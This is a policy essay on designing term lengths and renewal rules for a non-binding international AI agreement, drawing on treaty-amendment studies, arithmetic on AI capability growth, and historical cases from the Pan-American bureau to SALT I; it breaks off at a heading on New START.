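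The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to last indefinitely, but the states without nuclear weapons resisted. According to the 2016 book *The Continent of International Law*, states were still negotiating its duration six years after talks began. They settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide on extension. An open-ended AI agreement might similarly take longer to negotiate than one that sets a date for doubtful governments to reconsider.

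### Updating an agreement that has no end date

A drafter could leave the duration open and rely on the participants to revise the text. In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) examined how often states revise binding environmental treaties. They recorded every formal amendment and protocol (a supplementary treaty) to 371 such treaties, each concluded between 1945 and 2015 among at least three states. By the end of 2015, states had formally updated 141 of them (38%) at least once.

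The 1977 convention against the military use of environmental modification techniques is one of the unchanged treaties, although new techniques have appeared since. By contrast, states have updated the 1979 convention on migratory species eleven times. Its members meet regularly and can change the lists of protected species without renegotiating the main text.

Laurens and colleagues looked for conditions that make treaty updates more frequent, and the clearest were changes in participation. States updated a treaty sooner when some of the original signatories failed to ratify it or when many new states joined. For example, after China and India refused to ratify the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, the parties added a fund for developing countries in 1990, and both countries then joined. Written procedures for amending or supplementing a treaty roughly doubled the rate of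 updating. Regular meetings of the member states had no clear effect in the main analysis. But in separate analyses of amendments and protocols, treaties with such meetings gained amendments at more than four times the rate of those without, and protocols at about three times the rate. Committees of scientists and other outsiders made no reliable difference.

These are correlations, and negotiators who expect to revise a treaty may be the same ones who set up regular meetings. The study controls for features such as the treaty's subject and the disagreement among its members, but this only partly addresses the problem. A treaty that has never been amended is also not necessarily out of date. For example, the members of a 1996 convention on sea turtles in the Americas never amended it but supplemented it with many resolutions.

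Laurens and colleagues state that most international agreements last indefinitely, which seems to contradict Koremenos. They give no count, and the two studies cover different kinds of agreements. Most treaties in Koremenos's sample are between two states, as Helfer notes, and nearly half of the treaties in the 2009 version were economic. Large environmental treaties may well be indefinite more often than two-party investment or loan agreements. A frontier AI declaration with dozens of signatories is more comparable to the multilateral treaties, while an arrangement such as the British–Norwegian statement is more comparable to the two-party ones.

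International agreements are updated too rarely for a drafter to rely on later revisions to fix provisions that age quickly. Even in environmental law, where amendments and protocols are more common than elsewhere, most treaties had none. Non-binding texts are easier to revise because nobody has to ratify the change, but the AI summits have mostly produced new declarations and left the old ones as they were. Broad aims like those in the OECD principles can remain useful without updates, but specific numbers usually become outdated.

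### How quickly a threshold ages

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put it at 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

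If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* over a term of *t* months.

| Initial term | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | about 3-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | about 11-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | about 35-fold |
| 5 years | about 33,000-fold | about 380-fold |

Suppose a declaration asks developers to notify governments of any system that can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the best system at signature can complete 10-hour tasks. The first system would cross the threshold after eight months at the faster rate and after fourteen at the slower one. Two years after signature, the best system would complete 640-hour tasks at the faster rate and tasks of a little over 100 hours at the slower one. Either way, every leading developer would be notifying governments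 of systems that had become ordinary, and officials would need a different test to identify the exceptional ones.

The table is not a forecast; it shows how soon a threshold would become outdated if a given growth rate held. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours, so nobody can yet check the later part of such a curve. The rate could slow, but it has also been faster. METR's January figures for the period since 2024 imply a doubling every 89 days, or about 17-fold growth in a year. A threshold based on another measure, such as the computing power used to train a system, would become outdated at its own rate.

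A drafter can also use this arithmetic in reverse, starting from how much capability can grow before the threshold stops being useful. If it can grow by a factor of *k*, the longest sensible term is *d* multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of *k*. For tenfold growth, that is about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Allowing for hundredfold growth only doubles these terms, to 27 and 47 months. Setting a threshold far above current capability therefore extends the term less than one might expect, and the threshold covers no systems until they reach it.

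On these figures, the five-year term that Finke proposes (covered in a later section) is too long for a fixed capability threshold unless the participants can change the number during the term. Five years may suit the institutions around the threshold, because a secretariat that must recruit specialists and gain access to confidential test results would barely be working after a year. The figures support a term of one to two years for numbers and technical lists, and a longer one for the rest of the text.

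Very short terms also have drawbacks. Governments need months to consult their ministries and agree on wording, so under a one-year term they would start negotiating renewal before anyone had much experience with the text. Renewing too late can also leave a gap between agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent* recounts that when the US–Russian Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty expired in 2009, the United States lost its on-site inspections of Russian nuclear forces for more than a year, until a new treaty took effect. If an AI agreement includes access to laboratories or incident data, the participants should decide on renewal well before it expires.

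### Four ways to renew

The renewal rule determines whose consent is needed to continue the agreement. The main options differ in how much power a single participant has to block renewal and in what happens if a ministry does nothing.

Under renewal by consensus, the agreement continues only if no participant objects. Diplomats usually treat silence at the meeting as consent, but somebody still has to call the meeting and propose the decision. A stricter version requires written approval from every government.

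Under renewal by majority, the agreement continues if more than half of the participants approve. Because the agreement is non-binding, governments that lose the vote can stop taking part, whereas a treaty may bind them for another term. The vote therefore decides only whether the agreement continues for those who still want it, which makes the rule easier for a cautious government to accept.

Participants can also renew individually, and the commitment ends for any that does not confirm it will stay for another term. No government can end the agreement for the others, but so many may leave that the rest can achieve little. Signing successive summit declarations works roughly like this, as the previous section described, except that earlier commitments do not formally end.

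Under automatic renewal, the agreement continues unless a majority objects before the deadline.

### A model with ten parties

A simple calculation shows how much these rules differ. Suppose ten governments have an agreement that is popular by ordinary standards: each favours renewal with probability 0.95, independently of the others and of its own earlier decisions.

Under consensus, all ten parties must agree to renew. If each independently agrees with probability 0.95, the agreement has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving one renewal and about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of surviving five in a row. With 28 parties, the number of countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the chance of surviving even one renewal is about 24%.

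If renewal requires majority approval, it fails only when at least five of the ten parties are against it, which has a probability of about 1 in 16,000. If the agreement renews automatically unless a majority objects, at least six must object to end it, which has a probability of about 1 in 360,000. If each party decides for itself whether to renew, an average of 9.5 of the ten remain after one renewal and 7.7 after five, assuming that those who leave do not return.

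The results are different if the agreement has lost most of its support. The fourth column of the table shows the results when each government favours renewal with a probability of 0.4.

| Renewal rule | Continues once, at 95% support | Continues five times running, at 95% support | Continues once, at 40% support | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 60% | 8% | about 0.01% | Ends |
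| Majority approves | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 17% | Ends |
| Each party for itself | 9.5 of 10 parties stay | 7.7 of 10 stay | 4 of 10 stay | Ends for those who do nothing |
| Automatic unless a majority objects | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 37% | Continues |

Requiring consensus for renewal almost always ends an agreement that most parties no longer want, but it also ends many that nearly all of them want. Automatic renewal protects popular agreements but keeps unpopular ones in force more than a third of the time, so it does little for anyone who wants an end date to stop a non-binding commitment from becoming permanent.

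The two majority rules look almost identical at 95% support because the model assumes that every government responds. Suppose instead that each government responds only 60% of the time, and that support is still 95%. The chance of collecting six approvals falls to about 56%, while automatic renewal remains practically certain. Under consensus, renewal succeeds about 74% of the time if silence counts as consent, but less than 1% of the time if all ten governments must approve in writing. Whichever rule the governments choose, the drafter should therefore specify how to count silence.

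A shorter term also makes the agreement less likely to last under consensus, because it must be renewed more often. If the ten governments want their agreement to last ten years, a five-year term requires one renewal, which has a 60% chance of succeeding. A two-year term requires four renewals, and the chance that all four succeed is about 13%. A one-year term requires nine, and the chance falls to about 1%. A short term therefore needs a renewal rule that is easier to satisfy. Governments that insist on consensus should either choose a longer term or limit the clause to the parts that will become outdated soonest, so that a failed renewal does not end the whole agreement.

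### What the independence assumption hides

Real governments watch one another and bargain, so their decisions are not independent. If all ten always took the same side, consensus would succeed 95% of the time. If no two ever objected at the same time, it would succeed only half the time. The 60% figure lies between these limits, and the model cannot show where a particular group of governments would fall.

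Pressure often makes consensus easier to reach than the model predicts. A government that stands alone against nine others has to explain itself, and many doubters would rather let a weak text continue than take the blame for ending it. An accident or a sudden advance in AI could also change every government's view at once, in either direction.

Bargaining can make consensus harder to reach. The model assumes that every government that favours renewal will vote for it, but some may withhold their votes to obtain something else. Consensus gives the most leverage to the participant that would least mind the agreement lapsing. If one of the ten cares little about incident reporting but wants access to advanced chips, it can offer its consent in exchange for that access. Members of the World Trade Organization have bargained this way over repeated renewals of their moratorium on digital customs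 duties, discussed in the section on voluntary limits.

The agreement's non-binding form limits this leverage. If one government blocks renewal, the other nine can sign the same text without it the next day, and no parliament has to ratify anything. A veto therefore matters most when the others need the objector's participation. Only a few countries host the leading frontier AI developers, and if one of them withdrew, the other governments could be left with a promise about systems that none of them controls.

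For the same reason, a count of participants can be misleading when each party renews for itself. In the model, about eight of the ten governments remain after five renewals, but if only two of the original ten host frontier developers, the chance that both are still taking part is about 60%. A majority vote has the same weakness, since the eight governments without frontier developers could renew the text after the other two had lost interest. A rule could require the consent of named states as well as a majority, but this would give those states the veto that the majority rule was meant to remove.

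### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document on confidence- and security-building measures shows how consensus can affect a non-binding agreement with a regular date for revision. Under it, the 57 participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which include the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe, exchange information about their armed forces, announce large exercises in advance and accept inspections. The document describes these measures as politically binding, so it is not a treaty.

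The states adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and replaced it with new editions in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 2011 edition requires the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation to hold a special meeting to reissue the document at least every five calendar years. Between editions, the states can adopt individual changes, which take effect at once and go into the next edition. Reissues and individual changes both require consensus.

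The deadlines in 2016 and 2021 both passed without a new edition. Western governments wanted, among other things, to lower the threshold above which states must announce an exercise. It is still 9,000 troops, as in the 1992 edition, although armies have shrunk since then. In 2019 more than thirty states jointly sponsored a modernized draft. Russia declined to negotiate an update and blamed NATO's policy towards Russia.

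Under the ten-party model, 57 states that each had a 95% chance of agreeing would reach consensus only about 5% of the time. The model predicts the failure, but it treats the states' decisions as independent, when the same dispute blocked the update at both deadlines. Relations between Russia and the West had broken down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

The document stayed in force throughout because the duty to reissue it is a review clause. If it had been a sunset clause with the same consensus rule, Russia could have ended the arrangement in 2016 by withholding consent, and the other states would have lost a basis for requesting information and inspections. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain its troop movements near the border. Russia did not answer and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure gave Ukraine a recognized way to ask and showed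 the other governments that Russia would not reply, though it could not prevent the attack.

An end date would have threatened the inspections without making it easier to agree on a lower threshold. A majority rule would not have solved the problem either, because other states could have voted for a lower threshold but could not have made Russia announce its smaller exercises. Drafters of an AI agreement among rivals face the same difficulty. They can let information-sharing continue by default and put an expiry date on the threshold alone, but if the threshold lapses and the rivals cannot agree on a new one, the agreement will have none. Whether that is better than keeping an outdated threshold depends on whether the old one still covers anything governments need to know about.

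## Advisory conferences that did not bind governments, and what became of them

An advisory conference is a meeting of government delegates or experts that can make recommendations but cannot bind governments. It can leave behind recommendations, a schedule of further meetings, a permanent office, and shared technical findings. Some of these last much longer than others, so the effect of an expiry date depends on which one it applies to.

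The First International Conference of American States, held in Washington in 1889–90, is the closest precedent for a drafter, because it created an office with a ten-year term and a written renewal rule. The British colonial and imperial conferences, the League of Nations economic conference of 1927 and a 1958 meeting of experts on nuclear tests had no such rule.

### The Washington conference and its recommendations

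The US Congress authorized the Washington conference in an act of May 1888. The subjects in the act included a customs union, a common silver coin, regular shipping and uniform customs rules, according to a booklet by the International Union of American Republics (1901). The delegates were also to agree on an arbitration plan and recommend it to their governments. The American invitation described the meeting as consultative rather than policy-making, according to EBSCO's *First Pan-American Congress*. Eighteen countries sent delegates: the United States and every independent Latin American country except the Dominican Republic.

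Under the arbitration plan, the conference's most ambitious result, the American republics would have arbitrated all disputes that diplomacy could not settle, except those about a country's independence. The US Secretary of State, James G. Blaine, called it "the first and great fruit" of the conference. In *Message to Congress Transmitting a Report Relating to International Arbitration*, Harrison told Congress in September 1890 that ratification would be one of the most hopeful events in the hemisphere's history. No government ratified the plan, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation The hague peace conferences*.

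The customs union failed at the conference itself. Latin American delegates argued that they would get few concessions in return for the preferences they gave, according to *Washington Conference (1889)*. The US delegation opposed a Latin American proposal that foreigners should have no more legal protection than a country's own citizens.

Delegates had more success with work that a small group could finish without changing any government's policy. The new bureau compiled a dictionary of more than 50,000 commercial terms in English, Spanish and Portuguese so that customs officers could describe the same goods in the same way. The bureau finished it in 1897, and by 1900 the US Treasury and Paraguay had adopted it for their custom houses. Engineers also surveyed a route for an intercontinental railway, though nobody completed the line. A monetary conference in Washington in 1891 produced no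 common coin.

William Rockhill, the bureau's director, wrote in 1900 that the conference had achieved less than its organizers hoped, mainly because no permanent agency existed to follow up its recommendations. He had an interest in this explanation, since he was proposing to give his own bureau the job. The dictionary fits his explanation, because the bureau was clearly responsible for it and had the money to pay translators. But a better secretariat would not have removed Chile's objection to the arbitration plan. Chile had recently gained territory in a war with Peru and Bolivia, and its chief delegate refused even to discuss compulsory arbitration because he feared a permanent court that the United States would dominate.

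Some of the failed proposals returned eleven years later at the second conference, held in Mexico City in 1901–02. Delegates signed two arbitration treaties, one on compulsory arbitration and one on financial claims, according to ASAFAL's *Pan American Conferences* (2023). They also reaffirmed the earlier recommendation that foreigners should take their complaints to local courts and turn to diplomacy only when those courts had plainly denied them justice. The 1890 recommendations had no expiry date, but that did little to sustain them between the conferences, and governments could revive an idea whenever enough of them wanted to.

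### A bureau with a ten-year term

The conference had more lasting success with a modest proposal for an office to collect and publish trade information. An official report by the International Bureau of the American Republics (1906) reprints the terms in full. The countries would form an International Union of American Republics, represented by a Commercial Bureau in Washington under the supervision of the US Secretary of State. The delegates could not create the union themselves, so they were to send the plan home, and each government would tell the Secretary of State whether it was joining. He could set up the bureau once a majority had agreed.

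Harrison forwarded the plan in June 1890 in his *Message to Congress Transmitting Recommendations of the International American Conference*. Congress approved the money in July, and the first director took office in August.

Paragraph 17 of the terms dealt with duration:

- **Initial term.** The union would last ten years from the date of its organization, and no member could leave during that time.
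- **Renewal rule.** It would continue for another ten years, and then for further ten-year periods, unless a majority of members gave written notice that they wanted to end it.
- **Notice.** The Secretary of State had to receive those notices at least twelve months before the term expired.

The union would renew automatically unless a majority of its members objected. Of the rules in the previous section, this was the most favourable to survival. If all eighteen countries at the conference joined, ten would have had to write to Washington to end the union.

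Suppose, with invented figures, that each of eighteen governments independently has a 60% chance of wanting to end the union and a 60% chance of sending any notice or vote in time. The union would survive its first deadline about 93% of the time. If renewal instead required written approval from a majority, the union would survive less than 1% of the time.

Paragraph 16 allowed a majority to amend the arrangement at any time, and the members relied on this power far more than on the end date. They reorganized the bureau in 1896, 1899 and 1902, each time changing who controlled it.

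### How the bureau survived its first term

The bureau came closest to closing in the middle of its first term, when the renewal rule did not yet apply. Congress voted on its budget every year. The United States advanced the whole budget, up to $36,000, and then recovered a share from each of the other members in proportion to population. The United States' own share was $18,806, just over half. Congress first appropriated the full amount, but by 1894–95 it had reduced the total to $23,000, spread over three items.

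In the same legislation, Congress told the Secretary of State to report on whether the bureau should continue and whether the United States was obliged to keep it. Four years after the bureau opened, Congress was paying for most of it but did not know whether the country was bound. A modern drafter can avoid that confusion by stating expressly that an agreement is not binding, but such a statement would also have made it easier for Congress to stop paying.

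Argentina and Mexico wanted to leave by 1896, and Colombia by 1898. The International Bureau of the American Republics reports that neither the United States nor any other member ever acknowledged these attempts. The Argentine and Mexican ministers in Washington took seats on the bureau's new executive committee while their governments decided what to do. Colombia's representative refused his seat at first but joined after his government dropped its objections. All three countries stayed, and Mexico hosted the second conference in 1901.

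Rockhill blamed the bureau's troubles on its management. The Secretary of State alone supervised it, so other governments saw it as an annex of the State Department, even though they had pledged to help fund it. In April 1896, Secretary of State Richard Olney called their diplomats together and agreed to share control with four of them at a time. In March 1899 the members gave this committee the power to appoint and dismiss the director.

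Counting from August 1890, notices to end the union were due by August 1899, five months after that second reform. The members cited their experience of the 1896 arrangement, rather than the deadline, as the reason for the change, and the 1899 plan does not mention expiry. The bureau's own accounts show no sign that members debated or voted on renewal. By 1901 its booklet noted that the union had been extended for another ten years.

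The length of the term probably mattered more than the renewal rule. If the first term had been five years, notices would have been due in 1894, when Congress was cutting the budget and asking whether to keep the bureau. The ten-year term gave members time to fix the bureau's management before the deadline. The unanimous vote for the 1899 plan suggests that the bureau would also have survived a majority vote on renewal at that time. If renewal had required consensus, any of the three governments that had tried to leave could have ended the bureau.

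The bureau also had users outside the governments that ran it. In its first year, it received 38,000 requests for its bulletins from within the United States. From July 1900, Congress had 5,000 extra copies of the monthly bulletin printed for its members to give to constituents. The politicians who decided on the bureau's budget therefore had a personal reason to keep the bureau going.

### From commercial bureau to the Organization of American States

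The second conference gave the bureau new regulations for ten years, starting when the delegates adjourned in January 1902. The union and the regulations then had separate ten-year terms that began on different dates. Because the next conference could revise the regulations in any case, no one was under much pressure to act by either deadline.

The bureau's work had meanwhile grown well beyond its original task in 1890, which was to publish customs tariffs, port rules and trade statistics. In 1896 the members extended its scope to all subjects connected with their economic life, and in 1902 they made it responsible for the conference archives and for carrying out conference decisions. Over the next few years it organized meetings on coffee, customs and public health. The health meeting of December 1902 set up an International Sanitary Bureau, which is now the Pan American Health Organization.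 The members never had to decide on this expansion as a condition of renewal.

By 1906 the bureau employed 24 people and had a library of 13,059 books and pamphlets. Sixteen governments had promised money for a permanent building, and six had paid a total of $22,943. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie, who had been a US delegate in 1889, later paid for much of the building. The members evidently no longer thought of their bureau as an office facing possible closure every ten years, a prospect that would have made a building harder to justify.

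The office existed before the conferences had a regular schedule. Eleven years passed between the first conference and the second, which met because President McKinley suggested it and Mexico offered to host. According to the U.S. Department of State's instructions to its delegates, the second conference resolved that the third should take place within five years. The third opened in Rio de Janeiro in July 1906. The fourth, in Buenos Aires in 1910, renamed the bureau the Pan American Union. The First World War delayed the fifth from 1914 to 1923.

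Governments tried to give the Pan American Union a treaty basis in 1928, but the convention needed ratification by every member and never entered into force. The Union continued under conference resolutions until the Charter of the Organization of American States, signed in 1948, made it the new organization's secretariat. When the charter took effect in December 1951, the office, which was created with a ten-year term, had operated for sixty-one years without a treaty of its own in force.

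This is strong evidence that an expiry date alone does not keep a soft commitment from becoming permanent. The bureau had a clear end date and a written procedure for closing, but the default was to continue. The case is weaker evidence about commitments to restrain behaviour, because publishing trade statistics was a small burden on the members and harmed none of them. A limit on AI development would have more determined opponents, and some of them would send their notices.

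### British conferences with a fixed interval

Britain and its self-governing colonies began holding regular conferences before they set up an office for them. The first conference met in London in 1887, Queen Victoria's jubilee year. Edward Stanhope, the colonial secretary, called it purely consultative in his invitation. No second conference was scheduled, but the delegates worked out a separate arrangement for the Australasian colonies to help pay for additional British warships for an initial ten years.

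The interval between conferences became fixed in stages. In 1897 the participants thought periodic meetings desirable. In 1902 they resolved to meet at least every four years where practicable, and the next conference took place in 1907, a year late. The participants in 1907 adopted the name "Imperial Conference" and a four-year cycle, and called for a permanent secretarial staff to keep the governments informed between meetings.

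Alfred Deakin, the Australian prime minister, wanted a secretariat independent of the Colonial Office. Canada's prime minister, Wilfrid Laurier, feared that a permanent institution could encroach on his country's self-government. As a compromise, the British government put the secretariat's staff inside the Colonial Office, where they supported the conferences but had little independent influence. Canada's concern, which resembles the fear of lock-in, led governments to limit the secretariat's powers rather than its duration.

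The First World War prevented the meeting due in 1915, and after 1911 only the 1930 conference met exactly four years after the previous one. The last Imperial Conference met in 1937. Commonwealth prime ministers began meeting in 1944 without a fixed interval, and their governments created a new Commonwealth Secretariat in 1965. Governments therefore kept consulting each other after the schedule and the original staff were gone.

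The 1926 conference shows how governments can deliberately make a non-binding statement binding. A committee under Lord Balfour drafted a declaration that Britain and the self-governing dominions were equal in status and in no way subordinate to one another. The declaration changed no law. The British Parliament could still legislate for the dominions, and a British act of 1865 still invalidated any dominion law that conflicted with a British statute applying to that dominion.

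The conference proposed that experts work out what legal changes the declaration required. They met in 1929, and the Imperial Conference of 1930 approved their proposals. In December 1931 the British Parliament passed the Statute of Westminster, whose preamble refers to both conferences. The act allowed dominion parliaments to override British laws, and future British laws would apply to a dominion only with its request and consent. The act let Australia and New Zealand choose whether to adopt its main provisions, and Australia did so only in 1942 and New Zealand in 1947.

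Governments decided on each of these steps separately, so the declaration did not lead to binding law by accident, which is what drafters of non-binding texts usually fear. If the 1926 declaration had expired after three years, its supporters would have had to renew it in 1929, while the experts were still at work. Canada, South Africa and the Irish Free State wanted the change so much that they would probably have insisted on renewal. Still, a government that wants a declaration to lead to binding law should make the first term long enough for the lawyers to finish their work.

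### The economic conference of 1927

The League of Nations held a World Economic Conference in Geneva in May 1927. About fifty countries took part, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not League members. Governments chose most of the delegates, but the delegates spoke as individual experts and not for their governments, which made agreement easier. The conference concluded that tariffs were too high and that governments should stop raising them and start lowering them.

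For a year or two, the 1927 World Economic Conference seemed to have some effect. France and Germany concluded a trade treaty that August, and the general rise in European tariffs slowed. The League created a consultative committee to follow up the conference's recommendations, which met in 1928 and 1929. After the depression began, a conference on a tariff truce in early 1930 produced a convention that never took effect, the United States raised its tariffs in June, and most other trading countries followed over the next two years.

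The League already had an economic staff, who kept collecting statistics throughout the 1930s. They could report that governments were ignoring the recommendations but could not make them comply. This weakens Rockhill's argument that a conference mainly needs a permanent agency to succeed. Tariffs depended on national parliaments and on industries that feared foreign competition, and the League's staff had no authority over either.

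The conference's technical recommendation for a common system of naming and classifying goods in customs tariffs did much better. As in Washington, delegates could agree on this but not on lowering their tariffs. League experts published a draft in 1931 and a revised version in 1937, which European governments built on for the customs nomenclature they agreed in Brussels in 1950. Its successor, the Harmonized System, has been in use since 1988 and now covers nearly all world trade.

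The 1927 tariff recommendations lost their influence within three years without an expiry date, so it's hard to see what one would have added. At most, governments would have had to say openly in 1930 that they were abandoning the policy.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

For seven weeks in July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met at the Conference of Experts to study whether a control system could detect violations of an agreement to stop nuclear tests. It was not their task to decide whether governments should conclude such an agreement. They recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which they thought would have a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions down to 1–5 kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

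The conference left no permanent office and no plan to meet again, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union quickly accepted its findings as a basis for treaty negotiations. The negotiations opened at the end of October 1958, as the nuclear test moratorium was beginning.

The findings soon caused a dispute. Data from American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had estimated. In January 1959 the United States asked to revise the estimates. The Soviet delegation refused for months to discuss the new data, since the agreed report favoured its case for fewer inspections. American scientists then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Experts from both sides re-examined how to detect underground tests in late 1959 but could not agree.

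The 1963 treaty between the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground, where detection was most uncertain. Nobody built the proposed control network. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty revived the idea of a worldwide system and provides for 170 seismic stations among its monitoring facilities. Most of those stations now operate, although the treaty has not entered into force.

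Agreed technical findings can therefore cause a kind of lock-in. The experts' report bound nobody, but a government that liked its numbers had a strong reason to treat them as settled. A review clause would have suited the report better than an expiry date. If the delegations had agreed in August 1958 to meet again after any new series of underground tests, the American request the following January would have been routine. If the findings had expired, the negotiators would have had no common estimate and would have had to begin by arguing about one.

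### Which parts lasted

| Conference | Recommendations | Meeting schedule | Permanent office | Shared technical work | Renewal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1889–90 | Arbitration plan unratified; customs union rejected | None at first; a five-year limit set in 1902 | Bureau of 1890, later part of the Organization of American States | Dictionary of commercial terms, 1897 | Automatic for ten years unless a majority objected |
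| British conferences, from 1887 | 1926 declaration led to a statute in 1931 | Four-year cycle from 1907, loosely kept; last conference 1937 | Staff in the Colonial Office from 1907; new secretariat in 1965 | Expert report on dominion legislation, 1929 | None |
| Geneva, 1927 | Tariff advice abandoned by 1930 | Follow-up committee met in 1928 and 1929 | The League's existing staff | Customs nomenclature, still in use in revised form | None |
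| Geneva, 1958 | Control network never built as proposed | None | None | Detection estimates, disputed from 1959 | None |

Offices and technical standards lasted best in these cases. They had staff or regular users, and they continued unless someone made the effort to replace them. Recommendations that required governments to give up something of value mostly failed, whether or not an office promoted them. In the one exception, the 1926 declaration, the governments that gained from the change kept pressing for it. The AI summits have followed the same pattern so far, with the scientific report outlasting the work on thresholds.

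Only the American bureau had a written renewal rule. The rule probably did not save the bureau in 1899, when most members were content, but it meant that nobody had to organize support for keeping the bureau. One case cannot establish how such rules work in general, but this one shows that an institution can have a sunset clause with renewal as the default for decades while everyone treats it as permanent.

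The selection of cases also favours bodies that survived. The bureau left annual reports, a library and an official history because it lasted, while a body that closed after three years would have left much less. The 1901 booklet lists several earlier attempts to bring the American republics together, most of them now little remembered. Mexico issued invitations in 1831, 1836, 1839 and 1840 but never assembled a congress. War prevented a meeting planned for Panama in 1881, and the United States withdrew its invitations to another in 1882. Smaller congresses met in Lima and Santiago between 1847 and 1864 but left no permanent office.

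Many of those meetings aimed at binding alliances, so they are not a basis for estimating how often advisory conferences fail. They do show that seeking a binding agreement offered little protection against failure. The Congress of Panama in 1826 produced a treaty of "perpetual Union" with no end date. Colombia ratified it, but Mexico, Guatemala and Peru did not, and the follow-up assembly near Mexico City never met.

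## What happened when voluntary limits reached their end dates

Governments that have promised not to test a weapon, build missiles or tax imports give up more than the members of the American bureau did, so they have stronger reasons to stop complying when the term ends. The nuclear test moratorium, the trade moratorium at the World Trade Organization and the Iran nuclear deal were political commitments from the start. The SALT I agreement and New START were legally binding, and any of their limits that survived became voluntary when the legal term ended.

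### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

On 22 August 1958, a day after the Geneva experts finished their report on detecting tests, President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March, just after completing a series of tests, but resumed testing in September because the Western powers had not stopped theirs.

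Eisenhower also said that, as part of a future agreement, the United States would extend the halt each year if it found, at the start of that year, that an agreed inspection system was working and that wider arms control talks were making satisfactory progress. No other government could veto an extension under this rule. But the negotiators never agreed on an inspection system, so the rule was never used.

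Negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union set off two more explosions in the first days of November. Eisenhower said these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. In August 1959, two months before the year ran out, the State Department extended the American halt to 31 December. Britain and the Soviet Union then made pledges with no end date. Britain said it would not test while the talks were making useful progress, and the Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

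On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the American pledge would expire two days later. He blamed Soviet experts for the lack of progress on detecting underground tests. "We consider ourselves free to resume nuclear weapons testing", he said, but he promised to announce any resumption in advance. The United States then conducted no tests for another twenty months, although it was no longer committed to refrain. Resuming would have drawn protests around the world and might have ended the negotiations.

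France, which had made no commitment to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists they would resume testing in the autumn. His government announced the decision at the end of August and carried out the first test on 1 September. More than fifty tests followed in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to begin a new series in the atmosphere.

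The American government kept its pledge, which had an end date, while the Soviet government broke its open-ended one. This fits Koremenos's argument that short-term promises are more believable, though the Berlin crisis probably influenced the Soviet decision more than the wording of either pledge did.

The episode is more useful as a warning about notice. Eisenhower promised to announce any resumption of testing in advance but set no minimum notice period, and Khrushchev gave about two days' notice. Preparations for such a large series of tests must have taken months, and the other governments had no right to inspect the test sites. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". A notice clause protects the other parties only if the notice period covers the time needed to prepare. For a pause in training large AI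 models, notice would have to begin when a developer starts assembling the chips and data, since the other side may learn nothing from an announcement on the day training starts.

### SALT I after 1977

The United States and the Soviet Union handled the end of their first agreement on strategic weapons more smoothly. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), reached in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States could have 1,054 on land and up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union could have about 1,600 on land and 950 on submarines. The agreement was binding for five years from 3 October 1972. It had no renewal rule because both sides expected to replace it with a fuller treaty before it expired.

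By September 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union had not finished the treaty meant to replace the SALT I interim agreement. Ten days before the agreement expired, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with it while talks continued, provided that the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet government issued a matching statement two days later, and neither statement had an end date.

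Some members of Congress suspected that this was in effect an extension, since a 1961 law required congressional approval for agreements that limited American arms. The Carter administration answered that each government had only declared its own policy and could change it. A government can use a non-binding statement to cover the period between two agreements, but its legislature will probably ask whether it is avoiding a vote.

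The two governments signed the replacement, SALT II, in June 1979, but the US Senate never voted on it. Both governments kept to its main limits anyway, and to the older limits on submarines. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, yet in May 1982 he promised not to undercut the existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet navy dismantled older missile submarines as new ones entered service. In 1985 the United States disabled the missile tubes of an older submarine to make room under the limits for a new one.

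Reagan ended the US policy of observing the SALT limits in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. By then the two governments had used the 1972 limits as a guide for more than eight years after they expired, longer than the agreement had been in force.

Two conditions made this possible. The limits applied to launchers (silos and submarine tubes), which each side could count by satellite without the other's permission. Each government also expected to lose something if the limits ended. In the early 1980s US military leaders favoured keeping them, partly because the Soviet Union had open production lines and could have added missiles and warheads faster than the United States.

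### New START after February 2026

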